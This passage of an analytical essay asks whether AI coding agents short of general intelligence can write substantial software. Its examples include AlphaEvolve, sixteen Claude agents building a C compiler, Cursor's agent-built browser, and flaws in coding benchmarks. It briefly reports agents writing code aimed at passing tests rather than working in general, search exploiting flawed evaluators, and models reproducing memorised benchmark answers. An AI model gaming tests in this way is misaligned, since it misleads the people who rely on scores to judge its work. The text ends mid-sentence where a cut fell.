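AlphaEvolve also rediscovered most of the best-known constructions in a trial on 67 mathematical problems and improved several of them, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had reduced unnecessary writing in Google's Spanner database by 20%. In two days, it had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. A circuit it proposed is part of Google's next generation of AI chips. These are the company's own accounts of its successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails.

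Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that customers must supply a working program to start from and an evaluator that compiles, tests and scores each new version. The payment company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to try nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its models. A director at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, said engineers there "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

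Writing a good evaluator can be most of the work, because a program that searches for high scores will exploit any mistake in the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that the process begins with a human programmer setting up the system. By the standard used here, then, AlphaEvolve improves programs with the help of programmers rather than replacing programmers.

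A proof checker can also serve as the evaluator. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that design programs for quantum computers. The agents ran on Gemini 4 and proved their designs correct in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A correct proof rules out errors that tests might miss. One routine, which calculates the arcsine function, needs less than 1/290 of the computing resources of the best earlier version, according to *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026). But people dispute whether frontier models like Gemini 4 are general, so this result can't be credited to a narrow system.

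### Small programs with exact goals

In all these cases, a computer could check whether a candidate program was right or how good it was. FlashFill used examples, Sketch used a reference program, Amphion used a theorem, and AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve used a score. Most of the systems also worked in a restricted language, such as FlashFill's text operations or a small set of processor instructions, and most of the programs were short, often no longer than a page. Generated compiler parts are longer, and AlphaEvolve is not confined to a restricted language, but both still need an exact goal that somebody has written down.

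*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* draws a sceptical conclusion from this sort of record. It argues that some synthesis methods can't always satisfy the whole specification, others need an unreasonable amount of time or memory, and the rest work only with small languages or in narrow domains. The column attributes these limits to the hardness theorems discussed earlier. It also points out that people regarded these systems as useful tools for programmers, and that nobody hailed any of them as the end of programming.

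This accurately describes the systems up to about 2020, but not everything narrow systems have produced is trivial. Short programs can be very hard to find, as were AlphaDev's 17 instructions and the function used to build the cap set of 512 lists. They can also matter a great deal, because computers run the code for basic operations such as sorting trillions of times a day (Google DeepMind, 2023). AlphaDev's routines are non-trivial if software is judged by its novelty or use.

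That reply doesn't help much with the programs people usually have in mind. Finding a brilliant seventeen-instruction program is no evidence that a system could write payroll software. Measured by human time, the best evidence against the negative thesis is Amphion, along with Barstow's φ₀ for borehole measurements. They wrote programs of grade 1, or perhaps slightly higher, for people who didn't have to program. So N(1), the negative thesis for programs of grade 1 and above, was probably already false in the 1990s, though only in domains that specialists had spent years preparing. None of these narrow systems comes close to refuting N(3) or N(4). KIDS produced schedulers that might have taken a programmer months to write, but experts guided it through the design.

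Two obstacles kept these systems from writing larger programs. The search required too much computation as programs grew longer or the language richer, and somebody had to state the goal exactly. Language models have greatly reduced the first obstacle because they propose plausible code in any common language instead of trying every possibility. The second remains in AlphaEvolve, whose customers still have to write the evaluator.

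## Programs written by language-model agents

AlphaEvolve's customers start with a working program and a way to score it. In early 2026, people began asking coding agents for much more ambitious programs while giving them much less to start from. The most debated case is a compiler for the C programming language, which sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in February.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

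*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is a first-hand account by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. He had asked each model in the Claude 4 series to write a C compiler. The early models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Carlini wanted a compiler written from scratch in the programming language Rust, using only its standard library. It had to be compatible with GCC, the free compiler people normally use to build Linux, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. He specified a few parts of the design, such as the kind of intermediate code the compiler should use when translating C into the processor's instructions, but not how to implement them.

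Coding agents usually stop after a while and wait for a person to answer a question or give the next instruction. Carlini's harness started a new session whenever one ended, always with the same instructions: break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them, work out what to do next, and keep going until the result is perfect. Each of the sixteen agents had its own copy of the code, and they shared the work like this:

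1. An agent claims a task, such as handling C's "if" statements, by adding a small text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program Git forces the second to pick another.
2. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' changes into its own copy, uploads the result and deletes the text file.
3. The session ends, and the loop starts a new one that knows only what is in the files.

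No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. Because agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, Carlini told them to keep notes on the state of the project. Agents that got stuck often used these notes to list the approaches that had failed.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents for each of the compiler's roughly 100,000 lines. The model generated 140 million tokens, about 1,400 per finished line. A line of code is rarely more than a few dozen tokens, so nearly all of the output must have been commands, reasoning, notes and code that the agents later replaced.

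Hundreds of separate tests made the work easy to divide at first, because each agent could fix a different failure. Compiling Linux was harder to divide. All sixteen agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it didn't, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. For example, if the agents' compiler miscompiled one of 64 files, recompiling half of them with GCC would show which half contained the bad file, and six rounds of halving would find it. The agents could then work on faults in different files at the same time.

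The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously nasty one from GCC. Carlini lists these defects:

- Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part.
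- Its assembler and linker, the parts that turn a compiler's output into a finished program file, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It fails on some C projects and can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
- Its Rust code is reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

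Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

### What Carlini supplied

Carlini let the agents work without supervision for long stretches, but he put a lot of effort into their surroundings. Besides the goal and the design decisions, he supplied:

- compiler test suites, programs to check the results, and scripts for building open-source projects
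- new tests whenever he noticed the agents making a particular kind of mistake
- stricter automatic testing of every change, once new features had started to break old ones
- the comparison with GCC
- short, easily searchable test reports, and an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests
- special jobs for some agents, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster, criticising the design and writing documentation.

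Much of this is programming, though none of it is compiler code, and the dentist couldn't have done it. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding workarounds when the agents got stuck. That is a fair description, and Carlini himself says that the program checking the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

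### An expert's review

Chris Lattner, who started the compiler project LLVM and built the C compiler Clang on top of it, examined the code and history of the agents' compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that it had a classic structure, most of it in place from the first major change onward. Some of the names in its intermediate code come straight from LLVM. He called it a competent textbook implementation, like what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and saw nothing novel in it.

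Lattner still considered it a milestone, because the agents had kept the parts of a large system consistent with one another, whereas earlier tools had mainly written single functions. His most serious criticism was that several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought the reported bugs confirmed this.

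It isn't clear how long people would have needed to write the compiler. Some enthusiasts compared the agents' two weeks with the 37 years of work on GCC. Microsoft's Steven Sinofsky, quoted by InfoQ, replied that GCC already worked fully in 1987 for the C of that time, and that the remaining years went into keeping up with new processors, libraries and versions of the language. Carlini says $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler himself. At an experienced engineer's pay, that implies at least several months of work, which would make the compiler grade 3, or grade 4 if it would have taken more than a year.

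### Was it copying?

Many people's first reaction was that the agents had reproduced programs from the model's training data. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked whether Anthropic had spent $20,000 to "spit out code" it had already scraped. Lattner accepts much of the factual claim, as he thinks GCC and LLVM were clearly in the training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He also mentions that people found files, including some standard headers, that strongly resembled existing ones. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but that is a weak guarantee of independence if the model was trained on the originals.

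The agents deserve no credit for any files they reproduced almost word for word, but copying is a poor explanation for the compiler as a whole. Earlier Claude models had presumably trained on much the same public compilers, yet couldn't write one that compiled a large project. GCC's optimizations are also public, so an agent that could reproduce GCC from memory wouldn't have written a compiler whose output runs slower than code GCC compiles with optimizations turned off.

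Lattner finds the criticism ridiculous, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. The comparison is only partly fair, because a person learns from far less code and can more easily write code unlike the examples. Compilers also suit language models unusually well. Universities have taught compiler design for decades, the parts of a compiler follow consistent conventions, and a compiled program either works or doesn't. The compiler is therefore weak evidence of how well agents can write programs that don't closely resemble existing ones.

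*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) provides better evidence on that point, from late 2026. It describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. The benchmark's makers took the code that accompanied 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

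An agent that remembered the deleted code would still have to improve on it. With only 48 tasks, the margin of error on Opus 5.5's 58% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The agents didn't have to design the rest of the program or decide what counted as better. They had to fill in missing code that was very difficult to write. Sketch also filled in missing code, but the agents weren't told what form it should take.

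It could still be true that no system weaker than general intelligence can write software of a really new kind, and that would be worth knowing. But anyone who narrows the objection to this claim concedes that weaker systems can write the booking form and the payroll system, and probably most of the programs that people are paid to write.

### A million lines of browser

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, reported a larger experiment in January 2026, a month before the compiler. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files.

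Cursor had first tried an arrangement similar to Carlini's, in which equal agents claimed tasks through a shared file. It worked badly. Agents failed to release tasks they had claimed, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners examined the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without considering the rest of the project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Carlini probably managed without planners because the compiler's failing tests were already a list of small, separate tasks.

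The browser partly worked. The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that somebody would build one mostly with AI by 2029, and in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) he conceded that he may have been off by three years. According to Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Willison's comments, Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons had no styling, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the tab's name was garbled. The browser was an experiment that nobody would choose over an ordinary one. It had ten times as many lines as the compiler but was much further from doing its job, which is one more reason not to measure software by length.

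People did less work specifically for the browser than for the compiler. Lin describes long experimentation with the agents' instructions and the harness, which Cursor could reuse on other projects. He mentions no tests written for the browser and no corrections along the way.

Two of Cursor's other projects involved software that people use. Over more than three weeks, agents replaced the user-interface framework throughout Cursor's own code, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. On another product, an agent rewrote the video rendering in Rust and made it 25 times faster. Cursor had merged this code and expected to release it soon. This is the most useful of the three results and has the clearest measure of success, since anyone can time the rendering.

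### Can agents manage without ready-made tests?

Browsers have very large conformance suites, which are published sets of tests for whether a program follows a standard. Willison called these suites a "cheat code" for a project like this. Critics similarly argue that agents can build only what somebody has already built a checker for.

Relying on tests doesn't make the compiler a smaller achievement as software. A human team writing a C compiler would use the same test suites, and nobody would credit the people who wrote the tests with writing the compiler. For this reason, the imagined programmer used for grading here has the same tests as the machine.

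Whether tests already exist affects how far agents can work without programmers. No conformance suite exists for one dental practice's booking rules, so either a programmer or the agent has to write the tests, and the agent's tests are only as good as its understanding of the request. The comparison with GCC is even more unusual, because it required a finished program that already did what the new one was supposed to do. Someone who has such a program can usually just use it.

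### Fable 5.2

The strongest claims from the second half of 2026 concern Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that, before release, the two models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Fable 5.2 has also built an operating system from scratch.

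Formalising a proof means writing it as code that a computer can check. Mathematicians at Imperial College London began a five-year funded project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024. People have to supply the statement of the theorem, which is short. The checker rejects any gap in the reasoning, so it isn't enough for the agents to write code that passes a set of tests. This may be a more impressive feat of writing exact code with little help than the compiler. But nobody runs a proof to get a job done, and the people who doubted that weak AI could write software weren't thinking of proofs.

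The operating system is the sort of program they had in mind, but operating systems range from small ones that students write as coursework to Linux, which thousands of programmers have worked on for decades. How substantial an achievement this one is depends on what it can run, and the credit due to the model also depends on who wrote the tests. Anthropic's engineers worked alongside the model in the migrations, so those are at most examples of delegation.

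*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a much smaller example that needed almost no human help. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, sent Fable 5.2 one informal message asking for the most impressive thing he could share with his newsletter's readers, and he gave no feedback. No programmer specified or corrected anything. He judged the resulting video, which has a twist ending, to be about the level of a human expert. But his request was very easy to satisfy, because he would have been happy with anything impressive. Other clients have specific requirements. A dentist, for example, may need software that accounts for a colleague who takes no new patients on Fridays.

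### SWE-bench and its decline

People choose which projects to publish, and they rarely write about the ones that failed. A benchmark avoids this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has been the most widely used benchmark for coding agents. Its tasks come from real repairs to twelve open-source Python projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

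Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three experts and published the 500 best in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

One problem was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the fault report. In another, the tests covered three faults, but the task described only one. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

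The other reason was that the models had already seen some of the answers. Given part of one bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix that a programmer had written years before. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a feature that was not in the task description but appears in the project's later release notes. The training-data objection is therefore right about part of these scores, whether or not it is right about the compiler.

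OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Both kinds must affect the scores. By that estimate, a model that failed every broken task could not score above about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of them.

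### What maintainers accept

A repair can pass even perfect tests and still be one that no project would want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the repairs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

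They also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. To allow for such inconsistency, METR divides a model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The rejection rate of about half given earlier for machine-written repairs that pass the tests includes this adjustment. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

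Maintainers rejected some repairs for their style, but others broke other code or didn't properly fix the fault, so some repairs counted as "passing" didn't work. METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a rejected change, and that better instructions might have removed many of the problems. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025. The changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so the review provides little evidence about large programs.

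The coding company Cognition, which sells an agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than twenty maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. A criterion can be a blocker, which a solution has to meet. If a solution fails any blocker, its score is 0. Otherwise

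score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where cᵢ is the mark from 0 to 1 on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. On version 1.1, each result averages five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. Extra blockers can lower scores quickly. If a model meets each blocker 93% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 60% of the time when there are seven and 48% when there are ten. The table gives results for some of the models. The score for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's own comparison in November.

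| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

If all tasks count equally, Fable's score of 49.1% means that it met every blocker in at least 49% of its attempts, since no attempt can score more than 100%. The score isn't the share of its work that maintainers would accept, because a solution that meets every blocker can still lose marks elsewhere. The result seems rather good for changes to large projects that maintainers had spent years on. A skilled programmer new to the project would presumably fall short of 100% too, since METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted.

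FrontierCode also comes closest to testing the argument from incomplete requests. Its tasks deliberately omit some requirements. For example, a request may describe a fault in one part of a program when the same fault exists in a similar part nearby, and a solution that repairs only the first loses marks. Solutions should also reuse the project's existing code and follow its conventions, even when the request doesn't include these requirements. Cognition still finds that models have trouble inferring what users want and anticipating the long-term effects of a change.

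Most of the missing information is in the project's code, where an agent can look for it. But someone has to interview the receptionist to learn that a colleague takes no new patients on Fridays, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could replace the person who does the interview.

### Building a whole program to a specification

Benchmarks that ask for a whole program usually have to specify it much more exactly. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which the agent has to build a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The replacement must give the same answers as NetworkX on many kinds of network and run at least 5,000 times faster on one kind of problem. The instructions list the functions it needs and the ones it doesn't, and even specify how it should treat the number 1 and the value "true".

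This is a small version of the compiler project, with an existing program as the test oracle and a specification that only a programmer could have written. Cognition says models have become very good at this sort of task. Carlini also used the compiler as a whole-program benchmark by giving the project to successive models. Opus 4.5 (November 2025) produced a compiler that could pass test suites, and Opus 4.6 (about two months later) produced one that could build Linux.

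### Decay

Changing a program for years is harder than writing it once, and critics expect the quality of agent-written code to fall with every change. The compiler is a fairly good test of this, because in each of its nearly 2,000 sessions, agents had to extend code from earlier sessions.

Language models often write a function that the program already contains, and Carlini had to assign one agent to merge duplicates. By the end, repairs were frequently creating new faults. If each repair removes one fault and introduces r new ones on average, clearing F faults takes F/(1 − r) repairs. That is 2F repairs when r is 0.5 and 10F when r is 0.9, and if r reaches 1, the repairs never finish. Carlini described the compiler as having nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, which sounds as if r was getting close to 1.

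Better automatic tests lower r by catching new faults before they enter the shared code, which is why Carlini added them. A better model should lower it too. Lin reports that new agents could still understand the browser's million lines and make progress on them, although Cursor had to restart its agents periodically to stop them from drifting off course. The rewrite of Cursor's interface also changed code that people had maintained for years. Nobody has yet had time to find out whether agents can maintain a large program for a decade, and Lattner considers it an open question who will maintain the software that agents now write.

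Human programs also decay, and companies regularly abandon old ones because every repair causes new problems. So decay doesn't show that agents can't write non-trivial software. But it limits the grade they can reach, because a large program has to keep working through thousands of changes before anyone can release it.

### Security

Security flaws are harder to test for than ordinary faults. A test suite for the booking form would check that a patient who asks for ten o'clock gets ten o'clock, but it might well not check whether a patient can read other people's appointments by changing a number in the web address. An agent that works only until all the tests pass may leave such a flaw in place.

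Carlini thinks it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He used to be paid to break into companies' products, and he calls programmers deploying software they have never verified "a real concern".

People also write insecure programs, and agents can help find the vulnerabilities. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, one of its auditing agents found a vulnerability in code that an open-source project had already accepted. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people had checked the finding. An agent could in principle audit its own programs in the same way, though it would be better to use a different agent.

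Security flaws don't directly support the negative thesis, because an insecure program is still a program. They matter more to the question of human help. If nobody can responsibly release a program until a security expert has read it, and the expert's diagnoses go back to the agent as corrections, then a programmer has taken part. Requiring such a review is reasonable for a booking system that stores medical details, but may not be for a game like Doom.

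### Cases that meet both conditions

The C compiler easily meets the condition on software. It is at least a grade 3 program, with significant abilities as well as real defects. It fails the condition on human help as defined here, because Carlini, an expert programmer, had to use that expertise to write tests and a harness specifically for it. It would count under a looser reading of "without human programmers" that allows a programmer to write the tests but none of the program.

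The browser comes closer to having been written without a programmer's help, since a person who can't program could have asked for it and Cursor's harness wasn't specific to browsers. It is also a very large program. But anyone who requires a program to work well enough for people to use will hesitate to count it. Cursor's faster video renderer was useful, but it relied more on programmers, who had built the product around it and decided whether to merge the change.

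Neither of the two big programs from early 2026 is a perfect example at grade 3 or above, each for a different reason. Judging by both together, the remaining gap is probably not very large, especially now that models like Fable 5.2 are available. The gap is smaller at grade 2, since the dentist could describe a booking form in ordinary language and reject versions that get the Fridays wrong, and recent models complete tasks of that length about half the time when the specification is clear.

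Accepting one of these cases, on any reading, still leaves open whether the model behind it was weaker than general intelligence. Cursor preferred GPT-5.2 for long projects, and Carlini used Opus 4.6. Both are older than the models that people now seriously disagree about calling general intelligence. Mollick calls even Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, and his definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

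## Who bears the burden of proof

Each side of this dispute tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Skeptics ask to see a program that weak AI has written, while those who think it can program ask why that would be impossible. "Burden of proof" has at least three meanings here, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

### A duty, a presumption and a risk

In everyday argument, the burden of proof is the duty to support what you say. Bodlović (2020) describes it as an obligation that begins once someone challenges your position. Both theses are assertions, so anyone who asserts either one has this duty, and only someone who asserts neither is free of it. A sceptic who says "I haven't seen a convincing case" is expressing doubt, but one who says "no weaker system can do it" is making a claim about every system anyone could build. A sceptic who retreats to doubt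 when challenged and then returns to denial is dodging the duty, as is an enthusiast who retreats from "it can be done" to "nothing rules it out".

When both sides have a thesis, each must defend its own, and the only thing left to settle is who goes first. *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (2002) points out that the order becomes an issue only after the person who was challenged has challenged the other side in return.

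The burden can also mean a presumption, a position that holds until there is enough evidence against it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) borrows an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, B opposes this, and M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money and B wins. Wigmore called A's burden the risk of nonpersuasion.

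How much evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof. American courts use several, which include, from weakest to strongest, a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. People arguing about AI rarely say which standard they are using, so two of them can agree on every fact about Carlini's C compiler and still disagree about whether it proves anything.

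The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished in 1988 between a global burden of proof, which applies to a whole discussion, and local burdens, which arise as people make particular arguments. If I claim that agents wrote a compiler by themselves, I carry the global burden. If you answer that they copied it, you have to support that, but failing to do so wouldn't by itself prove my claim.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected in 2007 to importing all this from law. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold. In an ordinary discussion, people often just want to become more or less confident, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular level. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that trials and everyday arguments share enough structure for the legal distinctions to be useful. On the two theses, Hahn and Oaksford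 seem to me to have the stronger case, because nobody has to decide between them.

Presumptions can also do damage. For years doctors assumed that stomach ulcers required excess acid, and they dismissed the evidence that bacteria cause them. According to the online course provider FutureLearn, a double-blind trial in 1988 clearly demonstrated the role of the bacteria, but America's National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. The course quotes the view that doctors erred by placing too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory.

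It isn't obvious which thesis should be presumed true. The philosopher William Lycan argued that anyone who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument", which favours the positive thesis. Karnofsky, in the 2011 emails, argued from the track record of software. Nearly all programs to date had given people predictions and suggestions and left the acting to them, so he considered this "the right default expectation" for AGI and wanted others to explain why it would be different. That presumption holds only to the extent that new systems resemble old ones, and people have since been quick to let coding agents act.

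Tallinn used the phrase in yet another sense, to allocate risk when mistakes are costly. On the phone in May 2011, he put the chance of dying from an AGI disaster in double digits and compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease. He said that, given such stakes, the burden "shifts to those who say that SIAI's [the Singularity Institute's] activities cannot be useful." Karnofsky and Tallinn never settled this. Karnofsky wrote in June that they had "a big disagreement" about where the burden lay, and suggested setting it aside.

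Part of Tallinn's argument is sound. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that some safety work removes, and C the cost of the work. The work is worth doing if

p × r × L > C

If L is a million times C and the work removes 1% of the risk, then p only has to exceed 0.01%. So when the stakes are high, one needs less evidence of danger before acting. But Karnofsky and Amodei's doubts were mostly about r, the share of the risk that the work would remove. Karnofsky thought people understood so little about this bomb, if there was one, that their ideas wouldn't help the bomb squad. Amodei added that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. If so, r is negative, and higher stakes make the work look worse.

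High stakes also don't make either thesis more likely to be true. A government might reasonably prepare for automated AI research even if it saw only a 10% chance that weaker systems could write the necessary code. A dental practice that stores medical records should want far more than 90% confidence in an agent's program before releasing it without a programmer's review. The two could need these different levels of confidence even if they agreed exactly about what AI can do.

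### One success and many failures

One genuine example refutes the negative thesis, though people can dispute whether it meets each of the three conditions.

Failures can't prove the negative thesis in the same way. Suppose n systems have tried to write a certain kind of program and all of them failed. Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the probability that the next m systems will all fail too:

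(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 99 failures, the next system has a 99% chance of failing. But the chance that the next 100 will all fail is only 50%, and it falls towards zero as the number of future systems grows. The rule also favours the sceptic, since it assumes that future systems will be no better than past ones.

No number of failures refutes the positive thesis either, because a believer can always wait for the next model. Believers therefore run little risk of being proved wrong unless they say when an example should appear.

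A lack of examples can still be evidence. Scientists often draw conclusions from negative results, even though textbooks since John Locke have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn argue that such arguments vary in strength, and that probability theory can measure this strength. Hatice Bayindir and colleagues at Cardiff University reported experimental evidence for this account, and *Rational argument, rational inference* describes how the same approach provides a standard for informal arguments, for which formal logic offers little guidance. Programmers know the principle from testing. A program with no known faults is probably good if it has been through a thousand tests, but not if nobody has tested it.

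Let a be the probability that, if the positive thesis were true, somebody would have produced an example by now and others would have heard of it. If the thesis is false, there can't be a genuine example, so finding none multiplies the odds on the thesis by 1 − a. Two made-up values of a illustrate the effect, starting from even odds. If a is 2%, as it might have been for very large programs in 1990, the probability of the thesis drops only to 49.5%. If a is 80%, it drops to 17%.

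When nobody has reported AI doing a task, the strength of that silence as evidence depends on the task, as Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 illustrate. In January she listed ten tasks, five that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). One was to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests. She was sure that this hadn't happened, because people have a strong commercial incentive to do it and she "definitely would have heard about" the first one. Another was to organise a birthday party for about 20 children. Nobody had documented a case, but one of the models she used for scoring rated it as probably having happened anyway. Cotra left it as unclear.

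The party also shows the difference between what AI has done and what it could do. Cotra suspected that agents might manage it if someone put more work into the harness and more money into computing than a child's party would justify. She thought something similar about simple story games written from a one-paragraph request. Games on sale probably involved more human help than that, but she expected a good general-purpose harness could already meet her criteria.

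The positive thesis is about what could be done, so it can be true before anyone has done it. Someone who relies on this should explain why there is no example yet. "Nobody has tried" and "it costs too much" are decent answers for a while. They become less convincing as more people try and the price falls, and millions of people have a reason to try because they would like software without having to pay a programmer.

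### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines evidence of different strengths. It multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | positive thesis) / P(evidence | negative thesis)

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. The example starts with even odds that the positive thesis holds for grade 3 programs, those that would take a skilled person between a month and a year.

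For image captioning the ratio is close to 1, because the captioners would have worked about as well whether or not the positive thesis is true. A ratio of 1.1 raises the probability of the thesis from 50% to 52%. Fifty independent pieces of evidence like this would multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, but fifty captioning results aren't independent, and each one after the first few adds little to what people already knew.

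Now suppose examiners accept that an agent wrote a grade 3 program without human programmers, and everyone agrees that the agent was weaker than general intelligence. Say there was a 50% chance of seeing such a case by now if the positive thesis is true. If the negative thesis is true, the examiners must have made a mistake, perhaps by overlooking a programmer's help. Say the chance of that was 0.5%. The ratio is then 100, and the probability of the positive thesis rises to 99%.

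The result changes a lot if people doubt that the builder was weaker than general intelligence. Let d be the probability that it was generally intelligent, judged from everything except the program. A generally intelligent system could write the program whichever thesis is true. If it too had a 50% chance of doing so, the ratio becomes

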